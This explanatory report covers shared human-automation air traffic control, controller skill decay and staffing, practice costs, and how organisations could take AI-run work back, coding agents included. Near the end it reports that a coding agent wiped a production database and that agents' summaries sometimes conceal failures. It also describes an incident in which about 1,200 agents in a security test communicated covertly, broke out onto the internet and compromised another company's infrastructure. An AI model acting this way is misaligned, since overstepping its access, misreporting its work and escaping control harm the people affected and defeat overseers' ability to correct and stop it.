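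De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) argue in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that assigning each flight entirely to either the controller or the software is better than automating one task after another for every flight. The controller then goes on doing the whole job, but for fewer aircraft. If the software instead proposes a solution that the controller has to check, checking it may take the controller as long as finding one, and the controller ends up watching the software as an instructor watches a trainee.

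Six Maastricht controllers tested sharing traffic with software, each in a 90-minute simulation with 15 to 30 aircraft in two combined sectors. The system suggested which flights to give to the software, but controllers could hand over any flight or take it back at any time. The software could change only an aircraft's level, and the controller had to resolve any conflict between a human-controlled aircraft and one controlled by the software.

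The controllers mostly ignored the suggestions and left the software in charge for 77% of the total flight time. They still gave about half of all clearances, often briefly taking back control of an aircraft to give it a more direct route. One controller left nearly everything to the software for about an hour, then redirected several aircraft by hand as a "test" of the automation, which De Rooij and colleagues suspect was due to boredom.

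All six controllers said they paid less attention to the software's aircraft, even though they knew they were still responsible for them. One was surprised by an alert about a conflict between a human-controlled aircraft and an automated one. The screen showed the software's flights in blue, and the controller explained that the aircraft had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft".

These controllers were working real traffic and giving clearances regularly, so inactivity probably did not cause the lapse. They apparently concentrated on their own flights, and they were not fully aware of the others.

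This could matter a great deal after a failure. If the software handles 23 of the 30 aircraft in a sector, roughly the share these controllers gave it, 253 of the 435 possible pairs of aircraft (58%) consist of two automated flights. The controller has had the least reason to think about those pairs. If the software and the controller handle 15 aircraft each, there are 105 such pairs (24%).

#### Choosing which flights to automate

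A later experiment by de Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, gave the software about half the flights and compared two ways of choosing them. Fourteen Maastricht controllers each worked the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, with 25 to 35 aircraft under control at most times:

- When flights were divided by traffic flow, the software took those that had to change level by less than 5,000 feet, as well as arrivals and departures at Amsterdam.
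- When they were divided by interaction, aircraft that were likely to come near each other went to the same side, so that either the software or the controller could deal with both.

Nine of the 14 controllers preferred the division by interaction, and it also seems to have worked better. Eight controllers each got an alert that two aircraft were about to lose separation when traffic was divided by flow, but none did when it was divided by interaction. The alerts occurred mainly because the software started some Amsterdam arrivals' descents late, which brought them into conflict with a westbound flight under human control.

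Eye tracking showed that when flights were divided by interaction, controllers' gaze followed their own aircraft more closely and the software's less closely. De Rooij had expected controllers to look less at the automated flights, because these would matter less to the flights under human control. Looking less at them is an advantage while the software works, but a possible drawback if it fails, because the controller suddenly has to separate the aircraft that have had the least attention.

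Giving the software more authority would involve a similar trade-off. In both experiments, controllers had to resolve conflicts between their own flights and automated ones, which gave them a reason to monitor the automated flights. De Rooij and colleagues want to make the software responsible for these conflicts too, so that controllers need to supervise it less. Controllers could then concentrate better on their own flights, but they would probably know even less about the automated ones.

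*Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control* describes an algorithm that divides flights mainly by how many interactions it predicts for each one. The algorithm also takes into account a minimum number of flights for each controller, which could keep people occupied during quiet periods. Two professional controllers took part in a trial.

#### Whether shared control would help after a failure

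Neither of the two larger experiments tested a failure. In the first, controllers could choose which flights to take back and when, while the software handled the rest. In the second, they could not take over the software's flights.

Shared control still seems the most promising of these approaches. A controller who is already separating 15 of 30 aircraft knows those flights, has just been giving clearances, and has only the other 15 to learn. A controller who has been watching all 30 has to start giving clearances without that recent practice. Even with shared control, however, the controller could not manage all 30 aircraft and would still depend on neighbouring sectors to stop sending traffic.

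Better information about the flights the software manages might also help. Controllers in the first experiment wanted to see where the software planned to start and finish climbs and descents. If the display kept these plans after a software crash, controllers would have some of the information that radar cannot show. But de Rooij and colleagues note that several studies of air traffic control found only limited benefits from explaining automation's decisions, and that controllers prefer a clean screen. They suggest that software could instead handle traffic as controllers would. A controller who had to take over would at least find the aircraft in familiar arrangements.

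Researchers could test shared control by stopping the software halfway through a run and giving the controller every aircraft. They would then compare how quickly the controller resolved conflicts between two flights the controller had already been handling, between two the software had been handling, and between one of each. If only conflicts involving the software's flights caused trouble, designers could try having controllers handle each aircraft for a few minutes before passing it to the software. People tend to remember their own actions best, so even a short period of control might make an aircraft easier to take back.

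## Keeping manual skill and enough controllers

The professional controllers who tested these methods separated aircraft by hand for a living, so even a bored one had the skill to take over. A supervisor in 2050 might lack that skill, either because they lost it through lack of practice or because they never learned it. A refresher course could help only those who had once learned it.

How many controllers belong to each group depends on when the software fails. Someone who gets a licence at 25 in 2034, a year before level 2 is due in SESAR JU's roadmap, will be among the last to learn by working out every clearance. That person will be 36 in 2045, when level 4 is due, and 60 in 2069. The first level 4 supervisors will therefore mostly be experienced controllers who are out of practice. If they recover well from early failures, that will be only weak evidence that their successors could do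 the same.

### What happens to skill without practice

According to EASA's *Safety Issue Report* (2021), people forget procedures easily, and the more steps a procedure has, the faster they forget it. Complex skills may last better if people have practised them thoroughly. A controller might therefore forget the checklist for a software failure but still see at a glance that two aircraft are on conflicting paths. A controller trained on automation would have had much less chance to learn to spot such conflicts.

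Few researchers have tested controllers before and after a break. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) describes an experiment with five Dutch military controllers, including a student and two instructors who no longer worked operational shifts. Each handled busy simulated traffic around Eindhoven and returned two to four months later for a second test, with the option to train in between. The average score was 7.0 out of 10 on both tests.

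Two people each had one test in which they scored below 6, the acceptable standard for handling busy traffic. One was an expert who had not handled busy traffic for 18 months and scored 5. The expert then trained for five sessions and scored 7 three and a half months later. The other was a less experienced instructor, whose score fell from 7 to 5 over a similar interval. Ten Hove and colleagues conclude that novices lose skill quickly, while experts lose it slowly and regain it quickly.

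That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The less experienced instructor had also been away from such traffic for 18 months before scoring 7, and had slept less than usual before scoring 5. Of the two recently licensed controllers, one stayed at 7 for busy traffic and the other dropped from 8 to 6. Both worked live traffic between the tests, so their scores do not show what happens without practice.

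The signs of lost skill may be more useful than the scores. Some participants shortened their radio calls or used a wrong callsign. Others concentrated on aircraft in conflict and missed the rest. The instructor whose score fell needed 31 radio calls to guide an aircraft down by radar, compared with an average of 16. After a failure in a crowded sector, those extra calls would take time that other aircraft needed.

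### Controllers after the pandemic

In spring 2020, air traffic in Europe fell by up to 95%, and many controllers had little to do for months. *The Effect to Human Performance and Wellbeing of Air Traffic Management Operational* (Vink, 2021) reports on a survey at Austro Control, the Austrian air traffic service. In July 2020, 94 controllers replied, 28% of those invited. Of those who replied, two-thirds rated the mental demands of their work as low or very low, and 40% worried about losing skill.

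Vink concluded from the survey and incident records that technical skills had not declined, most likely because staff had kept practising, partly in simulators. From July to December, human factors contributed to incidents about as much as usual, but more of the errors came from distraction and worry. Some people returning from long leave said they felt rusty.

This is reassuring about light traffic but weaker evidence about busy traffic, because controllers had few chances to show whether they could still handle it. They also rated their own performance, and the FAA's monitoring experiment found that controllers could lose awareness without noticing.

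According to ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2022), the Maastricht centre scheduled licensed controllers and advanced trainees for simulations with heavy traffic to maintain their skills until real traffic recovered. It called this high-intensity training. NATS, the British provider, ran a similar programme for controllers returning from furlough, described in its *Getting ready for regeneration*. Neither account gives test results, so it is unclear how much the practice helped.

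Hours on duty are a poor substitute for such practice. The controllers' federation, IFATCA, complained that some ways of keeping licences valid during the downturn complied with the rules without serving their purpose. The same could happen under automation if a regulator counted hours spent watching software as recent experience.

The pandemic was also easier to recover from than a software failure would be. Controllers had kept separating aircraft themselves, and managers had time to prepare for the traffic's return, whereas after a software failure controllers would have minutes to readapt. Even so, EASA's *Maintenance of ATCO skills* (2021), a guide for air traffic controllers (ATCOs) and their employers, warned that a rapid recovery in traffic would leave controllers too little time to readapt without special training or other measures. It suggested opening more sectors, restricting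 traffic and planning for about 10% more traffic than forecast.

### AUTOPACE's scenarios for 2050

The SESAR project AUTOPACE, which ended in 2018, tried to work out what training controllers would need to supervise automation. CRIDA, the research centre of Spain's air traffic service, led the project with four universities as partners. The researchers described two scenarios. Under medium automation, software proposes solutions and the controller chooses. Under high automation, the controller supervises and steps in only if the system fails. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* places both in 2050, although a related paper dates the medium scenario to 2035.

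The project's psychological model predicts how much attention a supervisor will have when something goes wrong. It draws on two theories. In the classical theory, a person has a limited supply of attention and has to keep it on the main task. In malleable attentional resources theory, the supply shrinks when there is little to do. If the second theory is right, a supervisor who has had a quiet hour may have less attention available when a failure requires a lot of it.

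In the model, supervisors also become less alert when they are overconfident in the software and more alert when they fear it will fail. Some fear could help, but a very anxious supervisor might cope badly with a real failure.

The researchers therefore proposed training in three areas:

- Technical training would cover how the automated system works and how to interact with it.
- Cognitive training would help supervisors keep their attention on the traffic.
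- Non-cognitive training would help them cope with stress and fear of a failure.

The project also considered what abilities and personality traits to look for when selecting future controllers. But it concluded that supervisors could take over only if they kept the skills that controllers have today, so the new training would add to the existing training rather than replace it.

AUTOPACE did not test any of this on controllers. Its researchers left their predictions about workload as hypotheses. They also produced a preliminary plan for experiments and studied whether a suitable simulator was feasible.

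#### Three failures traced through a model

In *Assessing operational impacts of automation using functional resonance analysis method*, Ferreira and Cañas (2019) studied how automation would change the work of air traffic control. Their method breaks an operation into functions, such as watching traffic or issuing instructions, and maps what each function needs from the others. An analyst can then trace how a late or poor result from one function affects the rest.

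Their model had 19 functions. In the move from medium to high automation, software takes over 11 of them, including evaluating incoming traffic, deciding on solutions and coordinating with other controllers. They then traced three failures:

- If the software that detects and resolves conflicts fails, the controller has to find solutions by hand. Traffic keeps moving in the meantime, so the controller has to go back and check it again. In the traced example, the controller surveys the traffic three times and makes a decision twice before the process is complete.
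- If the software that spreads out traffic in advance fails, a person has to produce those plans. Other programs still depend on them and may not cope with plans that arrive late or in a different form.
- If automated coordination fails, controllers can probably still talk to their neighbours, but they cannot handle as much traffic that way. Several control positions are likely to have the same problem at once.

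The first failure shows most clearly why skill matters, because the controller has to evaluate incoming traffic and choose solutions repeatedly and under pressure, after a career in which software may have done both. The second failure suggests that training alone is not enough. Ferreira and Cañas want the remaining software to keep working independently and to accept a person's input at irregular times.

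Subject experts checked that the functions were realistic, but no controllers handled failures in the study. The model is useful for finding weak points in a design, though it does not estimate how often a controller would recover.

### Wider areas and local knowledge

A controller who knows how to separate aircraft may still struggle in an unfamiliar sector. Manual control relies on knowing where traffic usually crosses, which levels neighbouring sectors expect, and which neighbouring sectors can take an aircraft early. This is why European controllers hold licences for particular sectors or positions. Even at Maastricht, only 11 controllers held licences in two sector groups in early 2022, and another 22 were training or waiting to train for a second, according to ATC Network.

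SESAR JU's plan to qualify controllers on the system instead of on sectors makes sense while the software works, because the software can store the local rules. The only specific skill the roadmap names for future controllers is an expert user's understanding of AI methods.

The plan could make recovery from a failure harder, because managers would have to divide a wide area into small sectors again before controllers could work it by hand. The controllers would then need boundaries and agreements they seldom used. During the pandemic, EASA warned of a milder version of this problem, in which controllers who worked combined sectors for long periods could forget the coordination procedures that applied only when all the sectors were open.

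Wider licences would also help in a failure. If every controller could legally work anywhere in a centre, managers could send people to the busiest sectors, which sector licences now prevent. A compromise would be to license supervisors for the whole area but require each to stay qualified to work a smaller home sector by hand. Managers would then have to roster enough people with different home sectors on every shift.

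### How many controllers there are to spare

Dividing up the airspace also takes controllers, and few are available now. According to Momberger Airport Information (2026), the FAA employed 13,164 controllers in September 2025. It was about 3,500 fully certified controllers short of its target, and overtime had increased as a result. The agency planned to hire 2,300 trainees in 2026.

Air traffic control in Europe is also strained. In the last full week of March 2026, en route delays totalled almost 17,000 minutes a day, 26% more than a year earlier. Momberger reports that limits on air traffic control capacity and staffing caused 73% of the delay, particularly in Spain and France. That figure combines two causes, so it does not measure how many controllers were missing, but it gives little reason to think that many were available as backup.

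A provider could use automation to ease the controller shortage. But if it stopped filling vacancies, it would lose controllers it would need after a failure and could not replace quickly. ATC Network reported that Maastricht needed three to four years to train a new controller and that about 70% of students passed. At that rate, an intake of 24 students produces about 17 controllers.

### What practice would cost

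Nobody appears to have published the cost of keeping controllers able to manage traffic by hand, but the staff time can be roughly estimated. Suppose a centre has 300 controllers who each work 1,500 hours a year. Each hour in the simulator takes an hour of the controller's time, half an hour of an instructor's, and an hour from someone playing the pilots. Two hours of practice a month then takes 60 staff hours per controller a year, or 18,000 for the centre, equivalent to 12 full-time staff.

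Controllers who practise on live traffic, by contrast, are also doing useful work. In the earlier example, each supervisor oversees 60 aircraft but can control only 15 by hand. If every controller works one shift in ten manually, the average falls from 60 aircraft per controller to 55.5, so the centre needs about 8% more controllers to handle the same traffic.

| Practice for each controller | Hours a year | Extra full-time staff for a centre of 300 |
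|---|---|---|
| Simulator, two hours a month | 24 | 12 |
| The same, with software playing the pilots | 24 | 7 |
| Simulator, eight hours a month | 96 | 48 |
| One live shift in ten by hand | 150 | 24 |

Each hour of live manual practice requires three-quarters of an hour of extra controller time, while an hour in the simulator requires two and a half staff hours. If supervisors oversaw only 30 aircraft each, manual shifts would need fewer extra people, about 16. But live shifts cannot safely include a sudden takeover of a full sector, so controllers would also need some simulator time.

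Software could make the simulator cheaper. Maastricht already uses speech recognition to reduce the work of the people who play pilots, according to ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC marks significant milestone in student air traffic controller training*. The calculation leaves out the cost of the simulators themselves, which would matter more if hundreds of controllers needed regular sessions.

The most important assumption is how much practice controllers need. Going from two hours a month to eight quadruples the simulator bill, and no experiment shows which is closer to the amount they need. The Dutch expert regained an acceptable standard in five sessions after 18 months away. If most experienced controllers could do that, a short course every year or so might be enough, although it would leave them out of practice for part of the time.

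None of these figures covers teaching the skill to someone who has never had it. New controllers now learn on live traffic beside an instructor. Training them this way would require sectors where people still separated the aircraft and instructors who could do the work well themselves. EASA was already worried about instructors losing their competence after about a year with few trainees. A centre that wanted human fallback in the 2060s would probably have to keep some traffic under manual control permanently, even after software could handle all of it.

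## Handing other AI-run work back to people

Researchers have studied for decades what happens when air traffic controllers have to take work back from software. Most other organisations began giving AI whole jobs much more recently, and few have tested whether their staff could do those jobs again. Writers on AI oversight therefore borrow from aviation, mostly its warnings about lost skill and attention. They have focused less on how much work people could take back.

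### How writers on AI oversight use air traffic control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for describing who oversees an AI system, what they watch and how they can step in. It applies the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

In the air traffic version, controllers and their supervisors oversee the AI in real time. Engineers and experienced controllers look for patterns of error over weeks or months, and compliance staff check that the organisation follows the rules. A controller can reject or change a recommendation, or turn off an AI function and go back to manual procedures. If the main systems become unusable, many organisations have a basic backup that does just enough for every aircraft to land safely.

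Gaube and colleagues write that infeasible oversight is almost unheard of in air traffic control. That is fair for control rooms where controllers still separate the aircraft themselves. It would be a poor guide to a level 4 sector, because the worked example never compares the traffic with the number of aircraft controllers could handle after turning off the AI.

The framework also ranks three ways oversight can succeed, from least to most demanding: handover, where people take over when the AI fails; error detection; and synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone. For air traffic, however, handover may well be harder than error detection. In the Delft takeover experiment, participants caught every staged mistake, but two lost separation once they had to run the sector.

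*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a fictional airport where AI recommends changes to the landing order. The example draws on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. In the paper's analysis, if the AI's advice keeps changing or takes too long to understand, controllers might start to ignore it or follow it without understanding it. The controllers in this example are still in charge of the traffic, so they would lose only the AI's advice if it failed.

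Other papers focus more on the loss of skills within organisations. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that removing an AI system does not restore the human capacity it displaced, because skilled staff may have left and taken their unwritten knowledge with them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people lose proficiency when they handle only complex exceptions and critical failures. Both papers, like Gaube and colleagues, cite Bainbridge's 1983 article on industrial plants, so their agreement is better evidence of that article's influence than of how well people can take over from modern AI.

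### Five questions about any AI-run function

The air traffic research suggests five questions to ask about any job that an AI system does:

1. Can work in progress pause? An aircraft in flight cannot stop, but a half-written letter can wait a week. Switching off the AI may not pause the work, however. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that instructions an AI agent has already issued may still take effect after the model stops. Messages it has sent, payments it has made and records it has changed also stay as they are.
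2. Can anyone stop new work from arriving? Air traffic managers can hold departures on the ground. A shop can close its website to new orders, but a hospital cannot stop people from falling ill.
3. How does the automated volume compare with what the available people can do? What matters is how many people can start in time, which may be far fewer than the number on the payroll. In air traffic control, one person may supervise several times as many aircraft as they could separate by hand.
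4. Can people read the state the system leaves behind? They need to know what the system has finished, what it has half finished and what it was going to do next. Aircraft are easier to inherit, for example, if the software used ensured separation.
5. Have those people practised recently? Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls a fallback "fictional" if an organisation has let the manual process it relies on wither away. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes temporarily removing the AI tool to see whether work continues safely.

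These questions correspond to the two times that the National Research Council's panel compared, the time people have to recover and the time they need. People have more time if work can pause and new work can be turned away. They need more time if there are too few of them, if they cannot tell what the system has done, or if they are out of practice. An organisation with very few trained people may still be safe if almost all of its work can wait.

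The questions help only once somebody knows that the AI has failed. Shelby describes a model that scores credit applications for a firm whose mix of customers is gradually changing. The model still processes every application on time, so the usual monitoring shows a healthy service even as the model's decisions get worse. As with a silent error in air traffic control, nobody would know to take over.

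### Taking software maintenance back from coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software in many steps with little human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews what happens to the developers who supervise them, using research on automation in aviation and elsewhere.

#### Pausing the work and turning new work away

Most software maintenance can pause, because a program that worked yesterday will usually work today if nobody changes it, and an unfinished change can stay out of the live version. The danger arises when an agent is acting on a live system. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about an agent that wiped a company's production database. Stopping an agent after that would not restore the data, so recovery would require a backup.

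Managers can also put off new features, but they cannot stop customers from finding faults or attackers from finding weaknesses. A team that lost its agents might have to fix security holes by hand while attackers still used AI to look for them. Shelby cites a May 2026 joint statement by the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury, which warned that frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled human practitioner.

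#### How much developers could do by hand

According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents produce actions and output faster than people can meaningfully review. Writing a code change usually takes longer than checking it, so developers who cannot keep up with reviewing agents' changes would fall even further behind if they had to write them all themselves. No good public figures exist for how many changes agents make per developer, so it is unknown how far behind they would fall.

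The gap matters more when more of the work is urgent. Suppose agents make 400 changes a week for a firm whose 20 developers could make five each by hand, or 100 in total. If 60 of the 400 are urgent, the developers can make all 60 and 40 others. If 150 are urgent, they fall another 50 urgent changes behind each week. Before the agents stop, the firm would need to know which changes are urgent, much as a controller has to know which pair of aircraft will meet first.

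#### Reading the code and staying in practice

The hardest part may be understanding what the agents have done. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, which found that developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. Experienced developers also took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests, or that an agent would do what its plan described.

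Developers who take over an agent's work have an advantage over controllers, because code doesn't change while they read it and most teams keep a history of every change. An agent's own account of its work is less dependable, because agents' reports sometimes conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking these summaries against the raw record of what the agent did. After a failure, that record would be a safer starting point than the summary, if it survived.

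They also recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, and that employers rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly proposes systems that assign tasks with people's learning in mind. This matters most for newcomers, who may never develop the skills to work alone. Experienced developers can also get into difficulty when they use an agent to write in a programming language new to them. Nobody has established how much practice would be enough, either in these settings or in air traffic control.

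Developers are probably more likely than controllers to take their work back without a disaster, because they can stop and read before they act. But they may take much longer to return to their previous volume of work. In the meantime, a firm may be able to switch to another company's model. This would be similar to having a second layer of automation like TSAFE, and it would help unless both models had the same weakness or the law restricted both.

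### Where the comparison breaks down

In the first few minutes, air traffic control is harder to take back than most work, but after that it has some unusual advantages. The standard for safe work, minimum separation between aircraft, stays the same when the software stops. Controllers can reduce the service drastically and still know whether they are meeting that standard.

A bank or hospital may have no such standard for working without AI. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should be legally required to maintain a defined minimum service when AI is interrupted, which might include assessing patients' urgency, authorising payments or maintaining the water supply. Perez finds no such requirement in existing laws on AI or on keeping services running.

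British financial rules come fairly close. As Shelby explains, firms must identify their important services, set the maximum tolerable disruption for each, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible circumstances. These rules already cover AI that supports such a service. But each firm sets its own limits, and a limit on outage length would not cover a system that kept running but gave wrong answers. Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a system can become before they treat it as having failed.

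Controllers' licences also show who is qualified to take over, whereas customer service has no licensed reserve. Shelby describes a hypothetical firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions, with a staffed contact centre ready to take the calls if the assistant fails. The main danger is that the firm gradually cuts the contact centre until it can no longer handle those calls. Each cut would save money, and customers would not notice while the assistant was working.

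Air traffic control also differs from other AI-run work in how long people would have to do the job themselves. Once every aircraft has landed, the immediate danger is over, even if passengers are stranded for days. Controllers therefore have to be able to work manually at once, but may need to do so for only a few hours. Hospitals and payment systems have no similar point at which the danger ends. Their staff might have more time to take over, but they would have to maintain an acceptable service for as long as the AI was unavailable, which could require more people than a brief emergency would.

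### Switching off a system that still works

An organisation may also decide to switch off AI that is working, perhaps because of a new law, a security flaw or doubts about its behaviour. It could then hand the work back to people in stages. An air traffic centre could first reduce its traffic and retrain its controllers, then hand them one sector at a time on quiet nights while the software checked their clearances. If the controllers struggled, the centre could stop handing over sectors.

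Even a planned removal can go wrong if managers do not know what their staff have forgotten. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm that chose to discontinue its software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of assets such as buildings and equipment. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not do the task without the software, and this caused major problems for clients. The loss of skill had not been obvious while the software was running. Staff found ways to recover, and this was only one firm with older software. Still, a trial week without it would probably have revealed the problem with much less disruption.

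A decision to switch off AI also does not always leave time to do it in stages. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. A method of bypassing the safeguards had prompted the order. After Anthropic blocked that method, access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

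The episode shows how suddenly a working system can disappear, but it was a weak test of whether people could manage without one. Fable had been public for only three days, too short for its users to lose skills or for employers to cut staff. Anthropic also argued that other public models had comparable capabilities, so many users could presumably have switched to another model. A similar order after several years of heavy use could be much more disruptive.

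By then, the organisation might also be reluctant to switch the system off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop an AI system but find them increasingly hard to use because it has no workable alternative. If the system crashes, people have to take over, but managers can keep postponing a planned handover while skills fade further.

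Handing work back in stages also assumes that the system is safe to leave running in the meantime. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal security test found a way to communicate with one another and broke out onto the internet. Perez reports that 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. An operator who discovered this would want to stop the agents immediately. If those agents were also running a service, staff would have to take it over with as little preparation as after a crash.
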